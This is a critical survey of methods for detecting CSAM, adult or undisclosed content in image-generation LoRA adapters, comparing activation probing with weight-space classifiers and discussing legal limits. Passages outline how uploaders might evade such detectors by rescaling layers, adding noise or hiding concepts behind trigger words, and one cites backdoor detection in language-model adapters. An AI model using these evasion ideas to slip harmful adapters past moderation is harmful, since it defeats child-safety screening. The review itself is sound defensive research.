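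This is weaker evidence than Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest. The pairwise test shows that the weights contain information about the collection, but it doesn't show that the safe-versus-adult classifier used that information. Recognising familiar collections should not help much with unfamiliar ones unless the two are similar. On SDXL, Gaussian probing partly recognised the collection and generalised better than the weights did.

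It is also odd for a content detector to score near chance on two safe collections, since paintings and holiday photographs differ in content and a sensitive method should detect the difference. The published scores are averages over all pairs within a class, so they could mask a few easy pairs among many hard ones.

Africa and colleagues provide better evidence. They reproduced Gaussian probing at the UK AI Security Institute on harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,024 probes and 30 steps.

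| What the classifier had to tell apart | AUROC | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, such as birds, scenes and textures | 0.986 | A different dataset for each category |
| Apparent age of faces (child, youth or adult) | 0.967 | One dataset |
| Animal genus | 0.860 | One dataset |

The seven-category score of 0.986 has the same weakness as the original study, since recognising the dataset would be enough to get the category right. But all the faces came from a single dataset of synthetic images, so their age could not be inferred from the source, and the age score of 0.967 is good evidence that the activations reflect content. Genus was harder to predict, perhaps because two genera of butterflies differ only in small details and the recordings are averages over the whole picture. Adding features read directly from the weights, described in the next section, raised the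 seven-category score to between 0.993 and 0.995.

### Rescaled adapters from Civitai

Safe and adult adapters shared online tend to differ in their training settings, a clue that the controlled study removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded SDXL adapters from Civitai and sorted them into safe and adult using the adapters' metadata, user reports and an image classifier run on the sample pictures. The adult adapters had a higher median rank (64 against 32), a higher median learning rate (0.0002 against 0.0001) and slightly more training steps (1,776 against 1,616). Higher values of all three settings tend to make the weight changes larger.

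The usual measure of a layer's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A classifier given only this number for each layer did about as well as the one given the projected weights, so that second classifier had probably been relying on size as a shortcut.

An uploader could exploit this by scaling an adult adapter down to the size of a typical safe one. To imitate the attack, the researchers trained both classifiers on unmodified adapters and tested them on adapters in which every layer had a norm of 1.

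| | AUROC, unmodified | AUROC, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Projected weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The false positive rate of the projected weights also rose by 20%. The fall in their AUROC is less certain than it looks in the table, because the confidence interval widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095 and still includes the original 0.920. The small rise for Gaussian probing may be due to chance.

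The paper reports a total of 1,118 adapters, but its class counts of 493 safe and 525 adult adapters add up to 1,018. Its table of training settings covers up to 508 safe and 547 adult adapters. The paper doesn't seem to have been corrected since its April 2026 version. An error of 100 adapters would hardly change the comparison, but the inconsistency makes the study harder to check.

The test may not represent a realistic attack. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the rescaling leaves the adapter's behaviour intact. A user can cancel a uniform reduction by loading the adapter at a higher strength, but the test rescaled each layer separately, and a single strength setting can't restore the original balance between layers. Some of the rescaled adapters may have produced worse images, or unusable ones.

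A site could also defeat the attack by giving every layer the same norm before classification. The test therefore shows a flaw in one way of reading weights, but it doesn't show that activations are always safer.

### Adapters specialised in CSAM

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on 126 adapters specialised in CSAM. The researchers never possessed these adapters, and all the material stayed with authorised organisations, which the paper doesn't name. The classifier had to sort these adapters, along with about 1,000 safe and adult adapters from Civitai, into safe, adult or CSAM.

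| Base model | CSAM adapters | Probes per adapter | CSAM adapters detected | Safe adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 18 | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 34 | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 74 | 4.21% |

The projected weights did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87 for telling CSAM adapters from the other classes. This is probably because 256 numbers per layer are far too many features for a classifier trained on a few dozen examples.

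The detector caught every CSAM adapter in the tests, but the samples were small. At 95% confidence, its true recall could be as low as about 85% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 92% on SDXL and 96% on FLUX. At 85% recall, it would miss 15 of every 100 CSAM adapters. These limits come from the formula for clean samples of images, with missed adapters in place of unwanted images.

Even these figures assume that the adapters are a representative sample, which they may not be. Authorised organisations can hold only what someone has already found, so well-hidden adapters are probably missing. Several adapters may also have the same maker or depict the same victim. If one of them was in the training data and another in the test data, the detector had an easier task than it would have with an unrelated adapter. Suriyakumar and colleagues reasonably withhold where the adapters came from and how they were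 verified, to avoid helping anyone find them, but this means readers can't rule out such overlaps.

A larger problem is that the safe and adult adapters came from Civitai, while the CSAM ones came from elsewhere. If people who make CSAM adapters favour certain training software or customised base models, a classifier could learn to detect those choices. The researchers expected adult and CSAM adapters to be the hardest pair to separate. Yet the detector caught every CSAM adapter, while the same method reached an AUROC of only 0.924 at telling adult from safe adapters on Civitai. Recall and AUROC are different measures, and mislabelled files on Civitai could explain part of the gap, but the same pattern would appear if the detector were partly recognising the source. Testing it on harmless adapters from the places where the CSAM adapters circulate would help settle this.

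The false alarms on FLUX also suggest that the detector was not responding to sexual content there. If it were, it should confuse CSAM adapters mostly with adult ones, as it did on the two older models. Instead, it flagged 4.21% of the safe adapters and only 1.90% of the adult ones. With just four probes, this difference could be noise.

Across the three models, the detector flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these may have been trained on abuse images and call for follow-up inspection. Until that happens, it is unclear how many of the flags are errors, and a site can't lawfully check by generating images.

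Zewe's article for MIT News reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying models specialised to generate CSAM. That figure is correct for recall in this sample, but accuracy also counts false alarms, and the detector raised some on every model. On a site where CSAM adapters are rare, a false positive rate of 4% would make most flags wrong. The article also says the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the test labelled adapters by their purpose, not their capability. The paper more cautiously calls the results "evidence of separability under the current data conditions".

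Training such a detector requires access to CSAM adapters, which few organisations can have. But an authorised organisation could train a linear classifier, which is only a list of numbers, and give it to a hosting site without handing over any adapters.

### Layers, text encoders and trigger words

The auditor has to choose which layers to record. Earlier research had found high-level concepts in the activations at the middle of a U-Net, so Suriyakumar and colleagues started there. No single layer was best on every measure, and they eventually combined several. For SDXL, they used layers near the beginning, middle and end of the network. FLUX has no U-Net, so they used one layer from each third of the transformer, for both the text and the image inputs.

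They compared four ways of combining the layers, from averaging the classifiers' probabilities to training another classifier on them, and found only small differences. A site would probably have to repeat the search for layers whenever a new type of model became popular. Africa and colleagues defined their reproduction only for U-Net models because FLUX has no middle block to record.

An adapter can also change only the text encoder. An empty prompt probably gives such a change little to act on, and recordings from the U-Net did not reveal any of these adapters. In the controlled study, the researchers chose at random whether to train the text encoder, the diffusion network or both, so about a third of the adapters should have changed only the encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording both networks raised recall by 28 percentage points and AUROC by 0.067 compared with recording the better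 of the two networks alone. The gains on SDXL and FLUX were smaller.

Africa and colleagues found that 49.5% of the adapters with detailed training logs had trained the text encoder, including some that also changed the diffusion network. Suriyakumar and colleagues list only diffusion-network layers for the CSAM test, so the perfect recall there may not extend to an adapter that changes only the encoder.

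Because Gaussian probing uses an empty prompt, it could also miss a concept that an uploader has used regularisation to hide behind a trigger word. The model may respond normally to noise without a prompt, in which case the average activations would reveal little. Ordinary training doesn't seem to hide concepts this way, since most of the Civitai adapters presumably have trigger words and Gaussian probing still separated them fairly well. But Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test adapters designed to respond normally without their trigger words.

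The researchers tested only one deliberate manipulation, rescaling, and ask others to look for more. For example, an uploader could try computing Φ(Δ) during training and penalising departures from a harmless adapter's values. The uploader would need to guess which layers the site records, and the penalty might make the adapter worse at its real purpose. Training software already alters a model's inner workings, so an uploader could automate the careful alterations that Zewe writes would be needed to evade the method.

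### Whether an undecoded latent is an image

Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team never runs the model "all the way to the end" and so never generates images, but the paper describes recording activations over 30 denoising steps. Both accounts can be true if the software stops just before the last prediction, or if "the end" means the decoder. In either case, almost all the noise is gone by the last step, and the latent is close to a finished picture in compressed form. The base model includes a decoder that could turn that latent into an image in one pass.

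US law may not distinguish a finished latent from the image decoded from it. The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*, which applies to the federal child pornography offences, defines "visual depiction" to include electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". The U.S. Code (2010) uses almost the same words in section 1466A, the obscenity provision that makes generating CSAM risky for testers. Congress added the wording on stored data to section 2256 in 1996, long before latent diffusion existed, but it describes a finished latent quite well.

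An auditor could reply that section 1466A punishes people who act knowingly, and that someone who feeds in noise with no prompt neither asks for an abuse image nor learns whether one has formed. The software can also overwrite each latent within a fraction of a second, and the older clause might not cover data held so briefly in a processor's memory, since Congress passed a separate clause in 2008 for transmitted data, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". The auditor keeps only activations averaged over hundreds of random starts, from which nobody could reconstruct a picture.

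The argument about knowledge is strongest when a site screens every upload automatically, and weaker when an investigator probes an adapter already suspected of being trained on abuse images, because the investigator can foresee what the latents may contain. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided methods that adjust the probes to improve detection, reasoning that the adjusted noise might lead the model towards CSAM and that searching for it could amount to intent. They still call Gaussian probing "a legally viable tool" for hosting platforms. Their test doesn't establish whether an ordinary company could legally use it, because authorised organisations handled all the CSAM adapters.

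A change in the law could remove the doubt. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn recommends a narrow federal safe harbour for companies that test their models. Arkansas and some other states already exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but these exemptions don't protect against federal charges. A federal safe harbour could explicitly cover undecoded latents.

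Auditors could also reduce the risk by stopping the run early. Halfway through the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, noise still dominates the latent. The published tests average over all 30 steps, so they don't measure how much accuracy would fall in a shorter run.

### What the researchers disclose and withhold

Suriyakumar and colleagues leave out merged models, combined adapters and base models. They hope to study base models next, which are harder because few exist to train a classifier on and their labels are less clear.

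The researchers acknowledge that the adult pictures they collected from the internet may include intimate images shared without consent. They planned to delete these pictures, and the adapters trained on them, once the paper was published. Deletion protects the people depicted from having their images copied further, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the controlled study with the same adapters. The researchers call for collections of adult images made with the subjects' consent, which would avoid this conflict.

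They also warn that a tool for flagging what a model has learned could gradually come to be used for censorship if no one sets clear rules and checks its decisions. A site could use the same procedure to find adapters for lawful adult content, or for anything else it had enough labelled examples of.

Some organisations may already be deploying Gaussian probing with Thorn. The researchers therefore ask anyone who finds a way around it to report the method to them privately, with working code, and to publish only after existing users have received a fix. This is normal practice in computer security. A fix may be harder to produce than for ordinary software, because it could mean retraining the detector on CSAM adapters that only a few organisations may hold.

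## Reading an adapter's weights without running the model

Gaussian probing produces no picture, but it runs the model tens of thousands of times per adapter, and it is unclear how the law treats the latents it creates. An auditor can avoid both problems by reading the weights in the adapter's file without loading them into a model. This approach comes from weight-space learning, in which researchers treat each trained network as one data point, as an image classifier treats a photograph. They collect many networks with known properties and train a classifier to predict those properties from the weights alone.

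### Raw weights and their summaries

*Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) provides the largest public collection of this kind for image adapters. It contains 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained in about 75 seconds of GPU time. The training pictures came from ImageNet and covered 264 narrow classes, such as individual dog breeds, within ten broad ones, such as dogs, cars and fruit. Each adapter learned one narrow class from 4 to 15 pictures. All the adapters have rank 1 and 99,648 weights, and were trained with the same settings.

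The classifier only had to identify each adapter's broad class, which guessing would get right 10% of the time. The largest test used 50,000 adapters, fewer than the full collection. Duszenko and Bielak compared the full list of weights with several shorter summaries.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
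| Principal components (200, or 1,000 in the largest test) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Five to seven statistics of the whole adapter | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |
| The same statistics for each A and B matrix | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |
| The same statistics for each product BA | 37.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% |

Principal components are the combinations of weights that vary most from one adapter to the next. They help when training adapters are scarce, because 700 are far too few to learn what each of nearly 100,000 weights means. With enough adapters, using all the weights works best.

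The third row is hard to believe. In the largest test, the five statistics were the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of all the weights. All of these except the median can be calculated from the statistics for each matrix, yet the classifier that received those scored almost 30 points lower. The third row also stays within about a point of the first at every size, as it would if a bug had given both classifiers the same input. Duszenko and Bielak conclude that five numbers can be enough, but someone should check the code before a site relies on that.

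On the set of 1,000 adapters, a classifier using only the best layer reached 97% accuracy, compared with 15.6% using all the weights together. That layer was a value matrix in cross-attention, where the prompt enters the network. Most self-attention layers gave accuracy close to chance. Every training caption named the broad class, as in "a photo of sks dog", so the classifier may have detected a trace of the word "dog" rather than of the pictures. It would not find that trace in an adapter whose captions all read "ohwx".

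The test on adult content used 160 adapters, half trained on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on ImageNet pictures. A classifier given the raw weights of one layer was right 98.1% of the time, while classifiers given the summaries reached only 60% to 67%. This evidence is weak because a classifier that only distinguished drawings from photographs would do just as well. Harmless anime adapters would have made a much better comparison group. Each run also had only about 32 test adapters, and Duszenko and Bielak chose the layer that performed best in evaluation, which inflates the score.

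### Changing a face by changing the weights

A classifier can succeed by picking up something incidental, as these examples suggest. A stronger test is to change the weights in the direction that supposedly encodes a property and see whether the pictures change. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues did this in *Adapters as Data* (2026), using published adapters that each depict one synthetic person. They fitted a direction in the weights associated with baldness and moved an adapter along it in small steps. The person's hairline receded and then disappeared, while the expression and skin tone stayed much the same. Adding glasses also worked well, but trying to make a face more oval had almost no visible effect.

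The main aim of the work was to compress adapters into a shared code from which a second network could reconstruct them. The code could represent both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, whose lists of raw weights differ in length. Handling different ranks matters for auditing because uploaders use ranks from 1 or 2 to over 100. However, faces reconstructed from rank-1 adapters were about 32% further from the originals, on a measure of visual similarity, with the shared code than with a code for rank 1 alone.

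Grävinghoff and colleagues studied only faces and did not try to detect harmful content. Their 64,974 adapters depict only 9,256 people, and adapters of the same person could fall into both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that this inflates their scores for predicting attributes.

### One change, many possible files

Reading raw weights has a more basic difficulty. An adapter changes a layer by the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A alters the whole file but leaves the adapter's behaviour as it was. In general, for any invertible matrix G with r rows and columns,

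(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so two files can have no number in common and still do exactly the same thing.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *W2T*. They trained 10,177 adapters on celebrities, one per person, and 11,788 on single photographs of birds, then tested how well classifiers could predict attributes such as grey hair from the weights. On the celebrities, three ordinary neural networks that received A and B directly had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.61. The researchers' own method, which first converts each product BA to a standard form, reached 0.90. On the birds it reached 0.74, while the ordinary networks did no better than guessing. Without the conversion, the method's scores fell almost to those of the ordinary networks.

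These adapters had rank 8. At rank 1, G is a single number, so only scale and sign are ambiguous, which may be why raw weights worked better for Duszenko and Bielak.

Han and colleagues also list some attributes on which their method was more accurate than classifiers applied to the photographs, such as wearing a necklace (96.4% against 89.0%). They are right to offer this only as context, because few celebrities wear a necklace in most of their pictures, and a classifier that always predicted "no" would also be highly accurate.

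The standard form is the singular value decomposition, which splits an adapter's change to a layer into separate parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each part, the right singular vector v describes what the update responds to in the layer's input, the left singular vector u is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σ is the part's strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Any two files with the same product BA give the same parts, apart from the choice of signs and the order of equally strong parts. Han and colleagues computed the parts in under a millisecond per layer, using a shortcut that works on the small matrices.

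### The direction an adapter adds

Africa and colleagues developed a detector at the UK AI Security Institute that reads only the first left singular vector, u₁, of each layer's update. They start from a simplified picture of what an adapter does. When the layer's input contains some cue a, the update adds a direction w to the output, with strength γ:

BA = γwaᵀ

For an input x, the update then adds γ(a·x)w. The cue determines how much it adds, and w is what it adds.

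If w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and γ = 5, the update is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). For the input (2, 7), it adds (6, 8), which is ten times w. The only nonzero singular value is 5, and u₁ equals w. Multiplying the matrix by 4 raises the singular value to 20 but leaves u₁ unchanged. Changing the cue a to (0, 1) gives rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), again with the same u₁. The vector (−0.6, −0.8) is an equally valid choice for u₁, so the software has to choose signs consistently across adapters.

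There is also a reason to prefer u₁ to v₁. In the usual way of training, B starts at zero and A starts with random numbers. The gradient is the change to the layer's weights that would increase the training error fastest, so training moves the opposite way. The first step changes only B, and if the gradient is waᵀ, the update becomes

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

where η is the size of the step. The random matrix A₀ distorts the cue, while w comes through intact apart from its sign. This is exact only for the first step, but the experiments agree with it. In the main benchmark, v₁ alone had an AUROC of 0.822 and u₁ alone had 0.979, and using both gave 0.977.

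A real adapter adds more than one direction, so Africa and colleagues prove a limit on how far a disturbance to the update can turn u₁. If g is the gap between the two largest singular values and the disturbance has size ε, smaller than g, the sine of the angle is at most ε/(g − ε). In the example above, g is 5, so a disturbance of size 0.5 can turn u₁ by at most about 6 degrees. The guarantee is weaker when an adapter has learned several things with similar strength, because g is then small.

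For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector takes u₁ from each of 16 cross-attention value matrices and joins these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers. The list has the same length whatever the adapter's rank, and computing it doesn't require a GPU. The classifier is usually logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities.

### Recognising seven kinds of subject

The main benchmark contains 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Africa and colleagues chose each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser at random so that these settings could not reveal its subject.

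| Category | Adapters | AUROC against all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of a given apparent age | 300 | 0.998 |
| Animals of a given genus | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |

The average is 0.976. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it fell to 0.50, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. When the detector had to choose one category per adapter, it was right only about 76% of the time, averaged over the categories, because it often confused birds, scenes, textures and animal genera with one another.

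The vector u₁ seems to contain little information about the training settings. Classifiers predicting an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from it performed close to chance. Captions don't explain the result either, since in a separate test the detector recognised the subject just as well when the researchers had trained the adapters with random captions. The single-layer result of Duszenko and Bielak lacks this control.

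Africa and colleagues also tried other ways of summarising the same matrices.

| What the classifier received | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First three left singular vectors | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| First left singular vector, u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values of each layer | 128 | 0.959 |
| Averages of the update's weights | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Overall size of each layer's update | 16 | 0.850 |

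They conclude that the direction of the update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not. The first claim is well supported, but the second is overstated, since 128 singular values contain no directional information and still reached 0.959. A better reason to prefer u₁ is that rescaling an adapter changes its singular values but not u₁.

Gaussian probing did slightly better than u₁ on the seven categories and worse on the two narrower tests.

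| Test | u₁ | Gaussian probing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, AUROC | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993 to 0.995 |
| Seven categories, average accuracy | 74% | 82% | 88% to 90% |
| Age of faces, AUROC | 0.993 | 0.967 | |
| Animal genus, AUROC | 0.987 | 0.860 | |

The accuracy figures come from the 860 adapters tested with both methods. Combining the methods cuts the share of wrong answers from 18% to between 10% and 12%, a larger improvement than the small change in AUROC suggests. Gaussian probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, and u₁ was better on the other four categories, so the two methods tend to make different mistakes.

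The choice of layer may partly explain the gaps on age and genus. Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle block of the U-Net, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several layers. Reading u₁ from the middle block also gave the lowest AUROC, 0.783, although that block contains only one of the 16 matrices.

The method also works on newer models, but each base model needs its own detector. On the seven categories, the AUROC was 0.997 for SDXL and 1.000 for FLUX.1-schnell. The lists for SDXL and FLUX have different lengths, so a classifier trained on one cannot take the other as input. Han and colleagues found that a detector trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked almost as well on adapters for version 1.5, but those two models are closely related and have identical layers.

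### Subject or source

Each of the seven categories has its own source dataset, so the detector could succeed by recognising the dataset instead of the subject. The same applies to Gaussian probing on this benchmark. The concern is realistic because Suriyakumar and colleagues found that raw weights can reveal the dataset.

The categories add to this problem. The animal genera include *Melanerpes*, a group of woodpeckers, with pictures from the nature website iNaturalist. The "birds" category uses pictures from another dataset, CUB-200. To score well, the detector has to separate woodpeckers from other birds, and the source of the pictures is one of the few consistent differences between them.

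Africa and colleagues used this overlap for a control. They trained a detector to separate birds from everything else, using birds from only one of the two sources, and tested it on birds from the other. The non-birds included butterflies from iNaturalist, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising that site's pictures.

| Bird adapters used in training | Bird adapters used in the test | AUROC |
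|---|---|---|
| Both sources | Both sources | 0.957 |
| CUB-200 | iNaturalist woodpeckers | 0.77 |
| iNaturalist woodpeckers | CUB-200 | 0.85 |

The paper concludes that u₁ encodes the bird and not the dataset. The scores are well above 0.5, so u₁ contains information about birds. But they are well below 0.957, which suggests that familiarity with the source contributed to that higher score. The two sets also differ in content, since one covers many species and the other a single genus, so the source may not account for the whole drop.

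For a hosting site, 0.77 and 0.85 are probably better guides than 0.976, because uploaders train adapters on pictures not represented in the detector's training data. At 0.77, the detector would rank a harmless adapter above a harmful one in almost a quarter of pairs. Training the detector on many different sources would probably help.

### Age as a benign proxy

Africa and colleagues used the apparent age of faces as a benign proxy and never trained or tested a detector on CSAM adapters. They consider this proxy the closest they could lawfully and ethically get to the part of CSAM that concerns children. Their 300 face adapters depict children, youths or adults, and all the pictures come from one dataset of synthetic faces. The detector separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, and with AUROCs of 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.

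Using a single dataset makes this much better evidence than the seven-category benchmark, but it doesn't rule out differences between image sources, contrary to what Africa and colleagues argue. Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) assembled the dataset, *AI-Face*, from 28 smaller sets of faces made with 37 generation methods. Some generators, including StarGAN and Midjourney, leave distinctive patterns in their images. If the children's faces came mostly from certain generators, a detector could learn those patterns instead of age. The same doubt applies to the score for Gaussian probing, which was tested on the same adapters. Balancing the generators across the age groups would remove this doubt.

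The age groups also don't match the legal boundary of 18. In AI-Face, a child is 14 or younger, a youth is 15 to 24, and an adult in these tests is 25 to 44. The youth group includes people on both sides of that boundary, so the test doesn't show whether u₁ can distinguish a 16-year-old from a 20-year-old.

A generated face has no true age, so the labels come from a model that Lin and colleagues trained on photographs of people of known age. In two checks on pictures that were probably difficult, its labels agreed with the majority of three human raters 77% and 86% of the time. Random labelling mistakes would make the detector's task harder, but the detector may also have learned any consistent bias in which faces the model labels as children.

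An adapter's training pictures may include both adults and children, so Africa and colleagues trained another 270 adapters on mixtures containing 10% to 90% children. They applied the existing age detector, which had learned only from adapters trained on unmixed sets. The probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly). This is good evidence that the detector responds to the amount of child content and not just to some feature of the unmixed sets.

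The probability passed one half when about 55% of the training pictures showed children. A site that flagged only adapters with a probability above one half would therefore miss most adapters trained on, say, 30% pictures of children and 70% pictures of adults. A lower threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

In a separate test, the researchers mixed a few pictures of faces into the training sets of otherwise unrelated adapters. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the pictures, u₁ distinguished these adapters from ones without added faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. This result is encouraging for finding small amounts of unwanted material, although faces should be easier to detect among unrelated pictures than children among adults.

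### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

Most adapters on a hosting site will have nothing to do with facial age. An age detector still has to divide its probability among child, youth and adult, so ideally it gives each about a third. Africa and colleagues tested their detector on 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest probability for each adapter averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, the threshold for a confident answer. The rate of confident errors on adapters like these could still be up to about 0.5%, by the formula for clean samples.

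The researchers then tested the detector on 100 harmless adapters trained on pictures of people. It again made no confident prediction, and its highest probability averaged 0.40. Africa and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the detector doesn't react to every face. But if most of an adapter's pictures showed adults, a good age detector should have predicted that with some confidence. The detector may not recognise age in pictures from an unfamiliar source, or each adapter may have learned from people of mixed ages, in which case uncertainty was the right answer. Labelling the 100 adapters by the ages of the people in their training pictures would show which explanation is correct.

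Africa and colleagues used two standard measures of novelty to flag adapters that look unlike the others, without training on labelled examples. The measures worked well for textures and scenes but had an AUROC of 0.49 for faces sorted by age, which is no better than guessing. An auditor who wants to find a particular kind of content has to supply examples of it, or of something close to it.

### Noise, rescaling and compression

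An uploader might alter an adapter's weights to hide its purpose, and saving the file at lower precision also alters them. Africa and colleagues trained the age detector on unaltered adapters and tested it on altered ones.

| Alteration | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| All weights multiplied by 0.25 or by 4 | 0.992 |
| Every layer given the same size | 0.992 |
| Weights stored with 8 bits each | 0.992 |
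| Weights stored with 4 bits each | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

The rescaling results follow from the mathematics, as in the worked example, so they mainly confirm that the software works. But they also show that not every method that reads weights has the weakness Suriyakumar and colleagues found in projected weights.

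The noise results are more informative. Random noise has little effect on u₁ because it spreads over many directions, while the adapter's update is concentrated in a few. For example, an update with 1,280 rows and 768 columns might add a single direction. If every entry receives noise as large as a typical entry, the noise's largest singular value is only about a sixteenth of the update's, so u₁ turns very little.

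Noise also damages the adapter. Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the raw weights of their face adapters and generated pictures with them. When the noise was half as large as the normal spread of the weights, the faces were still broadly recognisable. At three quarters, most had collapsed into texture, and at the full spread no faces remained. The two studies measured noise on different scales and used adapters of different ranks, so their noise levels can't be compared exactly. Even so, an uploader who relied on random noise would probably ruin the adapter before hiding it from the detector.

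Random noise is a crude attack, and a detector that withstands it may still fail against an uploader who knows how the detector works. Africa and colleagues report that some other evasions were moderately effective but withhold the details.

### Subjects hidden behind a trigger word

Gaussian probing might miss a subject that an uploader has hidden behind a trigger word. The weights, however, must contain whatever the trigger activates.

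Africa and colleagues tested this with 60 adapters that had learned faces of a certain age only in connection with the phrase "sks person". They also regularised these adapters with harmless pictures, which was intended to keep their other behaviour normal. Another 60 adapters learned the same ages openly. u₁ separated the three age groups perfectly for the open adapters, but the results for the concealed ones were mixed.

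| Age group | AUROC, learned openly | AUROC, behind a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Youth | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Average of child, youth and adult | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many groups there are, but the paper compares these figures with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Compared with 0.5, an AUROC of 0.96 is still very good and 0.83 is respectable, but 0.68 is weak. If the three groups were equally large, each had only 20 concealed adapters, and the true AUROC for youths could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.83.

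Africa and colleagues consider this pattern favourable because the detector did best on children, the group that matters most for safety. That is reassuring for adapters that depict young children, but the youth group includes 15- to 17-year-olds, whom the law also protects. Concealment may remove most of the detector's usefulness for adapters that depict these teenagers.

The researchers report the AUROC within each set of adapters, which suggests that the detector for concealed adapters was trained on other concealed adapters. A site could train such a detector by making its own concealed adapters, but it would have to guess how uploaders conceal theirs. A detector trained only on open adapters might do worse.

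Detecting that an adapter had a concealed concept was easier than identifying the concept. A classifier using u₁ separated the concealed adapters from the open ones perfectly. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where a detector that used only the weights made no mistakes on unseen adapters. A site still can't assume that every adapter flagged this way is suspicious, because hobbyists also use trigger words and regularisation.

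### From harmless adapters to CSAM

The age tests cover only one of the two elements of CSAM. An adapter trained on abuse images has learned about children and sexual content together, and its u₁ might not resemble that of an adapter trained on harmless pictures of children's faces. Many pictures of abuse also show more than a face. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) chose a proxy with two elements, a child wearing glasses, which is at least closer in structure to CSAM.

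An age detector would also flag harmless adapters, such as one a parent trains on pictures of their own child or one an illustrator trains on a young character. To separate these from abuse, a site would need a second detector for sexual content and some evidence that the two detectors work together on adapters that contain both youth and sexual content. Gaussian probing currently has much more direct evidence, because Suriyakumar and colleagues trained adapters on sexual content and also tested the method on 126 real CSAM adapters, while Africa and colleagues did not train any on sexual content.

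Africa and colleagues' main detector reads only the cross-attention layers, although in a small test, feed-forward and projection layers revealed the subject equally well. They did not test the detector on changes to the text encoder, and they don't know whether it could identify an adapter that changes only the text encoder. Suriyakumar and colleagues object that some methods of this kind assume every adapter changes the same layers, when the adapters people share change different ones. A site would probably need several detectors, each for a different set of layers.

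Nearly all the adapters in the benchmark taught one concept. Adapters on hosting sites often teach several, and u₁ describes only the strongest change in each layer. Using the first three singular vectors might help with those adapters. The benchmark can't establish how much, even though three vectors had a small advantage there, because few of its adapters had a second concept to detect.

An authorised organisation that already holds CSAM adapters could settle some of these doubts by applying the age detector to them on an ordinary computer, without generating any images or latents. It could also train a detector directly on those adapters. On the harmless categories, u₁ reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with only three training adapters per category and about 0.97 with 80. Suriyakumar and colleagues had access to 74 CSAM adapters for FLUX alone.

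## Finding a concept that the uploader did not disclose

Qiu and colleagues cite a study that flagged 33,804 of 221,304 files on Civitai, about 15%, as targeting real people. A moderator who doesn't know what an adapter depicts could run PAIA, the denoising-error test, on a long list of names. However, a longer list produces more false alarms, and no list can include every private individual. A list of celebrities, for example, would miss an adapter trained on somebody's neighbour. The alternative is to start from the adapter and work out what it adds to the base model.

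### Searching for differences from the base model

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, which describes how two sets of images differ. VisDiff captions 20 images from each set, uses a language model to propose differences between the captions, and checks each proposal against all the images with CLIP. The hardest test included comparisons such as people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. VisDiff's first proposal earned 61% of the available marks, and the best of its first five earned 80%, with half marks for a partial match. A moderator could use VisDiff to compare images generated with and without an adapter, but would miss a hidden concept if none of the prompts made it appear in the images.

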